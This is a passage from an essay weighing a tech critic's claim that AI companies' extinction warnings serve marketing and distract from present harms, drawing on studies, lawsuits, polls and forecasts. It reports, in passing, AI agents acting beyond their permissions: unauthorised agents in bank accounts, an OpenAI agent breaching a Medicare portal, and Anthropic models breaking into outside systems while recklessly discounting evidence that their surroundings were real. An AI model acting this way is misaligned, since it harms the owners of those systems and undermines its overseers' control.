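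Hurst adopted Duran's thesis in Creative Good's *The end of the world and our chance to stop it* (2026). He wrote that the tech oligarchs were trying to tear down democracy and build "privately owned feudal states". In his view, they talk happily about the apocalypse because they expect a better or even eternal life after it. He wrote, "The end of the world is aspirational for these bozos." To show how powerful they had become, he quoted the historian William Dalrymple, who compares Big Tech to the East India Company at its height. Nvidia, with about 42,000 employees, had a market value close to Germany's annual output.

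A year earlier Hurst had told Thiel that these were not the last days. Now he wrote that the stakes were "as high as they have ever been". His tone had changed, but the two statements are compatible, since a crisis can be grave without being the final battle.

Ord counts an inescapable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, so a world of permanent feudal states would probably qualify. Hurst does not seem to expect such a world. He hoped that democracy could solve the problem in "a generation or two", and after the midterm elections he wrote for Creative Good that "growth at any cost" could be defeated.

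One can also apply the marketing argument to Hurst's own warning. He urged readers who felt the urgency of the threat to come to his Gel conference, and told them the price would go up after 9 September. A conference ticket is a tiny financial interest compared with trillions of dollars, but Hurst was still using a catastrophe to sell something. Nobody would conclude from this that he did not believe his warning or that Duran was wrong.

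### "It's going to destroy us all"

Two weeks later Hurst finally took on warnings of extinction directly. Creative Good's *Ghost in the Machine shows what we're fighting against* (2026) recommends a documentary that he thought summarized his past decade of work well. He complained that the press now seemed to ask only whether AI would kill everyone. He wrote that the hype came from "the oligarchs' desperate need to keep the AI bubble inflated". In his view, this was why the oligarchs compared AI to a god or a nuclear weapon, or warned that "it's going to destroy us all", while also promising a cure for cancer.

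This is Bender and Hanna's pairing of boosters and doomers, though Hurst did not use those words. His claim was also stronger than in 2023, when he said only, in the "sassy AIs" column, that talk of living machines was useful to the companies. He now said that their need for money produced the warnings. He offered no evidence about what any executive believed or intended. He also called it a laughable contradiction to say that AI will kill people and cure cancer, but the two claims are compatible, just as radiation can both cause and treat cancer.

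Hurst added the distraction argument in the same column, writing that the real harms of AI "go unreported". His examples were a government unit that analyses people's finances and the US Border Patrol's use of license-plate scanners to track millions of drivers. He had learned about them from the Associated Press and 404 Media, so "under-reported", the term he used later in the column, was more accurate.

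Hurst conceded that "in a way, the tech oligarchs are right to warn us about AI", but wrote that they were doing it "in the most self-serving way". He thought it more accurate to warn about an alliance between Big Tech, AI and government that threatens privacy, democracy, the economy and the environment.

### Where Hurst stands on the AI safety community

Hurst has not set out his view of the AI safety community in any of these columns, so it has to be inferred. He mentioned effective altruism once in the September column, in a list of the documentary's themes that also included labor exploitation and environmental degradation. That is plainly unfriendly, but he gave no argument there against the movement or longtermism.

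Even so, Hurst and safety campaigners both distrust the AI companies and want governments to restrain them. When Thiel suggested that calls to regulate AI might be the Antichrist's work, Hurst defended "regulatory guardrails on a dangerous technology".

Hurst and AI safety researchers disagree about where the danger comes from. Hurst blames the owners, so in his view better owners and firmer laws would largely remove the danger. Safety researchers also fear that even a well-meaning company could accidentally build a system that does something none of its makers wanted. Hurst's first concern is people whom AI is already harming, while longtermists give great weight to everyone who might live later.

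Their remedies could even conflict. Hurst wants antitrust action to break the power of a few giant companies. Someone who shares Ord's worry about a race between companies might fear that more competitors would make it worse. Hurst could answer that companies race for monopoly profits, and that a less concentrated industry would give them less reason to race.

Hurst's largest omission is that he does not separate the heads of AI companies from independent researchers. In the September column he listed calls for a pause among the "breathless announcements from the AI companies", although the best-known call, the pause letter, came from a nonprofit. He accused journalists and Congress of parroting the oligarchs, and described the struggle as "Silicon Valley vs. the rest of us". The allies he named were Bender, Hanna, Douglas Rushkoff, Arvind Narayanan and Adam Becker, all critics of the industry's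 claims. He did not say which side Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio would be on.

Véliz's questions would help here, because who benefits from a warning depends on whether it comes from an executive about to sell shares or a retired professor. Hurst has sometimes made this distinction in practice. He gave Ord a friendly hearing in 2020, and he often quotes Gary Marcus, who signed the pause letter. But he has not made the distinction part of his argument, and without it the financial motive he describes explains only some of the warnings.

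### Monsters, and a normal technology

For Halloween 2026, Hurst broadcast an hour of frightening technology news. The notes to *Monster stories* (Hurst, 2026) begin with a report that major American banks had found unauthorised AI agents, programs that act on their own, in customers' accounts. The next item is about Muse, Meta's personal agent, which reportedly keeps a page on every person in its user's life and updates it hourly. Hurst also covered delivery robots that film the streets, and a 78-year-old retired professor whom Philadelphia police arrested for standing in front of one.

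The bank story is hard to reconcile with what he had written five weeks earlier. In September he had listed "security breaches by autonomous agents" among breathless company announcements, along with superintelligence and the death of everyone within ten years. In October he treated agents in bank accounts as a real danger. The obvious difference is that the October warning came from banks, by way of Marcus, and not from an AI company. But a breach, unlike a forecast, has already happened, and it is no less real when the company responsible reports it.

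Hurst ended the show's notes with a section headed "Who are the real monsters?", which begins with Google's illegal felling of 250,000 trees in Finland for a data center. He gave his answer four days later in Creative Good's *AI bots have begun showing their contempt for humans*, about a prankster who talked gibberish to an AI job interviewer until its avatar scowled and said, "This is pathetic." Hurst concluded that companies were now programming machines to show contempt for people. He wrote that the machines were "not really possessed" because "they're designed that way by the real monsters", meaning tech company leaders.

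In 2023 he had instead attributed Bing's hostile messages to the angry writing its makers had trained it on. That explanation seems at least as likely here. Hurst had only one video as evidence, did not name the company that made the interviewer, and had no evidence that anyone wanted it to act angry. If nobody did, the scowl is a small example of a system behaving in a way its makers did not intend, which is what safety researchers worry about. The company would still be responsible for using it on job applicants.

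Hurst sounded much calmer in November, when he told Plutopia News Network that AI would become a normal technology. "AI as normal technology", a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rejects both utopian and apocalyptic forecasts and argues that people can keep control of AI. Hurst still condemned the industry's leaders, saying that the names of Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg would "live in infamy" once people understood what the oligarchs had been willing to do "in order to buy one more mansion".

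His position of 2023 has therefore mostly survived. He still thinks the machine is not alive and the company behind it is the threat. He is now readier to say that AI can be useful, and to accuse executives of spreading fear for money. The bank agents are harder to reconcile with this position. He hopes that AI will run on people's own computers, under different leaders. If a program on one of those computers got into a stranger's bank account without being told to, he could not explain it by saying that an oligarch had designed it that way.

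## Evidence on whether the warnings sell AI and hide present harms

By September 2026 Hurst was writing that AI companies warn of extinction because they need money. Even if he is right about their motive, the warnings could still be accurate. Suppose the head of an AI company announces that its new model can break into hospital computers. The announcement may be true or false, and it may earn the company money or cost it money:

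| | The announcement earns money | The announcement costs money |
|---|---|---|
| It is true | The model can do it, and hospitals pay to have it test their defences. | The model can do it, and the government forbids its release. |
| It is false | The model cannot do it, but hospitals pay anyway. | The model cannot do it, but the government forbids its release anyway. |

Learning that the company profited rules out the right-hand column but leaves both rows open. The motive still affects how far to trust the executive. If the executive would have made the announcement whether or not it was true, the announcement gives listeners no reason to believe or disbelieve it. They need other evidence, such as tests by people with nothing to sell.

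### What people worry about after reading doomsday headlines

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested the distraction argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in the first half of 2024. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) reported the results in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

They divided the participants into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a catastrophic threat, one about its present harms, and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome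 was within ten years and how much it would matter. The table gives the effect of reading the catastrophe headlines.

| Rating | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000 people) | June (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not comparable | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not comparable | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36* | +0.07* |
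| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42* | +0.11* |

*Not statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses.

The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Only one result suggests that they distract from present harms. In May, readers of the catastrophe headlines thought present harms would matter less, but the result narrowly missed significance after the correction. It did not recur in the larger June experiment, where participants consistently thought AI more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

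*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, overstated the study's result in taking it to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Participants read only five headlines, far fewer than people see in years of news coverage. They could also rate every risk as worrying, while editors, legislators and funders, whom the researchers did not study, have to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating chatbots as people, likewise says that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. Hoes was more careful than the paper's title, saying in a University of Zurich announcement that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of present problems.

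### Lawmakers, and two uses of the tobacco industry

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked at institutions. They broke the distraction argument into four effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves.
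- It helps companies turn public discussion towards the future.
- It leads politicians to write laws for future systems.

For each effect they asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

They found most of the links weak. Yearly funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT explained this better than the warnings did, since the product attracted the money and rapid progress then caused the fear. Their main example on legislation is California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 vetoed a bill about catastrophic risk from the largest models and signed several about present problems such as deepfakes. If the warnings were distracting from present harms, we would expect the opposite.

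The veto fits Fast Company's suspicion that Altman preferred rules that legislators were unlikely to adopt, but the deepfake laws still passed. Swoboda and colleagues also conceded that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing bias from training data would reduce a present harm but might not reduce existential risk.

Risto Uuk, one of the paper's seven authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. By Hurst's test, that is a reason to check the paper's evidence before accepting its conclusion, and Newsom's decisions, at least, are easy to check.

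AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated decision-making, reached the opposite conclusion the following year. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) described how American cigarette executives met in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research, a tactic other industries copied. He argued that AI companies do something new by shifting attention from present harm to a possible future one and presenting themselves as the only people able to control it.

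His evidence comes mainly from official language. A 2016 American government document and a 2021 European Commission document discussed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the words of the extinction statement in a speech and seconds later praised the "voluntary rules" that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. According to Kayser-Bril, she pushed a few months later to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law.

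The speech is Kayser-Bril's best evidence, because in it someone with power over the law expresses both fear of extinction and trust in the companies. The rest of his evidence is mostly about timing, but ChatGPT also appeared between 2021 and 2023 and would have changed any official's list of risks. He quotes no official who wanted a weaker law because of extinction. He thinks the executives probably didn't plan the strategy together, and more likely saw the story working and pushed ahead. He also complains that none of the executives who asked for a moratorium in 2023 kept to it. The complaint is fair in Elon Musk's case, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had not signed the pause letter.

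Swoboda and colleagues argue that executives usually play down the dangers of their products, so the influence of AI executives on policy probably comes from money and power, as it did for cigarette companies. Technology companies still play down dangers too. Kayser-Bril notes that when Meta and YouTube were accused in court of designing addictive products, their experts answered that the evidence was too weak. Fischer, in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, reported the state's allegation that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings and concealed serious risks of ChatGPT. A company that warns about future systems while disputing the harm done by present ones is behaving as we would expect if the distraction argument were right, but any company with good lawyers would dispute such claims.

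### What the warnings have earned and cost

Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction had raised investment, and nobody seems to have produced any since. Even Anthropic's sale of shares to the public does not show such an effect, because the company's revenue had multiplied, which is enough to explain investors' interest. The sale, on 19 November 2026, raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion and was the largest of its kind ever, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Years of warnings from the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had evidently not frightened investors away.

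Alarming talk does not seem to have won Anthropic many users among the general public. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported that in a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, 44 percent said they used ChatGPT and 6 percent said they used Anthropic's Claude. This is only weak evidence against the marketing argument, because Anthropic sells mostly to businesses.

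The argument is stronger for warnings of cyberattacks, because customers can buy protection from hackers but not from extinction. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies signed a letter about a "limited window" to prepare for widespread attacks that use AI, and asked for more government investment in defences. Some of the signers sell such defences. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter* accused the companies of fighting safeguards while they issued the warning.

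The warnings' drawbacks for AI companies are easier to document. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in San Francisco under California's unfair competition law, asking the court to stop them from developing or releasing new models. Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the complaint relies partly on the companies' own statements about the danger. Amodei had given a one-in-four chance that the future with AI goes "really, really badly", and Musk had spoken of "civilization destruction". In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, the plaintiff in a similar, earlier suit in Hawaii described asking a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI could demonstrate the safety measures it had itself called for.

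The San Francisco court has yet to decide, so those quotations may cost only legal fees. Other cases have gone further. In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Florida's original complaint, however, was about harm to children and did not depend on statements about extinction.

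These lawsuits also count against the distraction argument, because they cover both present harm and future danger. In October eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. In the same lawsuits, the states asked for an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values.

Polls show that people can distrust AI companies and still use their products. Between 2024 and 2026 the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33 to 49 percent, yet about six in ten told Gottfried and colleagues they were not confident that American companies would develop AI responsibly. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found that respondents disliked AI companies and their leaders and thought they had too much influence over lawmakers.

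It is hard to say how much the warnings contributed to this. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reports that the share of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 to 52 percent between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT spread in the same period as the two open letters, so either could be responsible. The warnings continued after that, but in June 2026 the figure was still 52 percent. Opinion can also improve, as it did when favourable views of AI rose from 42 to 46 percent in a month, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026). People often fear harms close to those on Hurst's own list, since 71 percent expect AI to reduce the number of jobs and the same share expect it to make their personal information less secure.

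### Campaigners who want the companies stopped

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement, which Amodei signed. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's share sale, the Center led a campaign against his company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while racing to build AI that improves itself. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reported the Center's more detailed charges. The Center says Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as a core advantage, dropped its commitments to pause on its own in February, and lobbied to weaken safety bills.

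This is the marketing argument, made by people who think the danger is real. The signers include Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the leaders of PauseAI and ControlAI, and David Krueger, who had proposed the extinction statement. Gary Marcus, whom Hurst often quotes, also signed, as did Émile Torres, a philosopher who campaigns against longtermism. A person can therefore accept Hurst's account of what the companies gain from their warnings and still fear extinction.

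These campaigners do not fit Hurst's larger story well, because they do not profit from AI sales and many of them want the companies to stop. Critics can answer that sincere people may still be useful to an industry. Kayser-Bril thinks politicians and journalists took up the extinction story because they found it easier to relate to than statistical bias. If he is right, it hardly matters who tells it. The statement against Anthropic gives the critics' answer some support. A company can benefit from a reputation for safety only if investors and employees believe AI is dangerous, and independent researchers did much to convince them.

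But the campaigners can be useful to the companies in one way without being useful overall, because they also demand laws and moratoriums that would cost the companies a great deal. If the Center is right that Anthropic lobbied against safety bills, the company did not see all of the campaigners' work as free advertising.

### How inflated were the predictions?

In February 2026 Hurst called AI "essentially just advanced statistical computation". That is a defensible description of how a language model works, but it became a poor guide to what one can do. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematics questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports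 that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about the limits of efficient computation, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

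A proof is correct or incorrect whatever produced it, so the word "just" in Hurst's description adds nothing to his argument. He could still say that such feats are publicity. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, made a related complaint in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They wrote that the companies' pursuit of famous problems harms mathematics, whose real aim is understanding, but they accepted that AI can now solve major problems. The proofs also don't show that AI is "godlike" or that an ordinary office needs it.

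Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of effective altruism. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, which fits Hurst's suspicion that they exaggerate, but almost everyone else had expected too little progress. The public and the "superforecasters", people with excellent records of prediction, were furthest off.

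For example, the superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they had reached $100 billion by July. Good marketing would also raise revenue, but it would not raise test scores. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September.

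A reader who heavily discounted the companies' forecasts because of who made them would therefore have been further from the truth than one who discounted them a little. But these were short-term forecasts about ability and money, so their record does not show whether Amodei's estimate of a one-in-four chance of a terrible future is too high or too low.

### Dangers that companies disclosed late

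If danger sells AI, a company has a reason to publicize it when its program breaks into a government system. In September 2026 Hurst listed such breaches among the companies' "breathless announcements". But the Australian government did not learn until that month that an OpenAI agent had breached a portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

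Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May or June. The delay does not prove concealment, because a company may need time to notice a breach or investigate it. But months of silence are hard to see as advertising. A company may well talk freely about the dangers of AI in general but be slow to disclose a danger it has just caused, because a breach has a victim who may sue and a warning about future AI does not. The Medicare case supports this narrower complaint better than it supports Hurst's.

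The break-ins also test Hurst's belief that the danger lies in the people who own the machines. Swoboda and colleagues call a similar view the Argument from Human Frailty. According to this argument, AI threatens humanity only through human failings such as carelessness and malice, so dealing with those failings would be enough. They object that if every accident counts as a human failing, the claim is true of any technology and doesn't help identify what to fix.

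Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been wrongly told that they were in a simulation, and a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. More careful staff might have avoided these mistakes, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found that the models had also discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. New owners of the models would inherit that problem and still need someone to work out why it happens.
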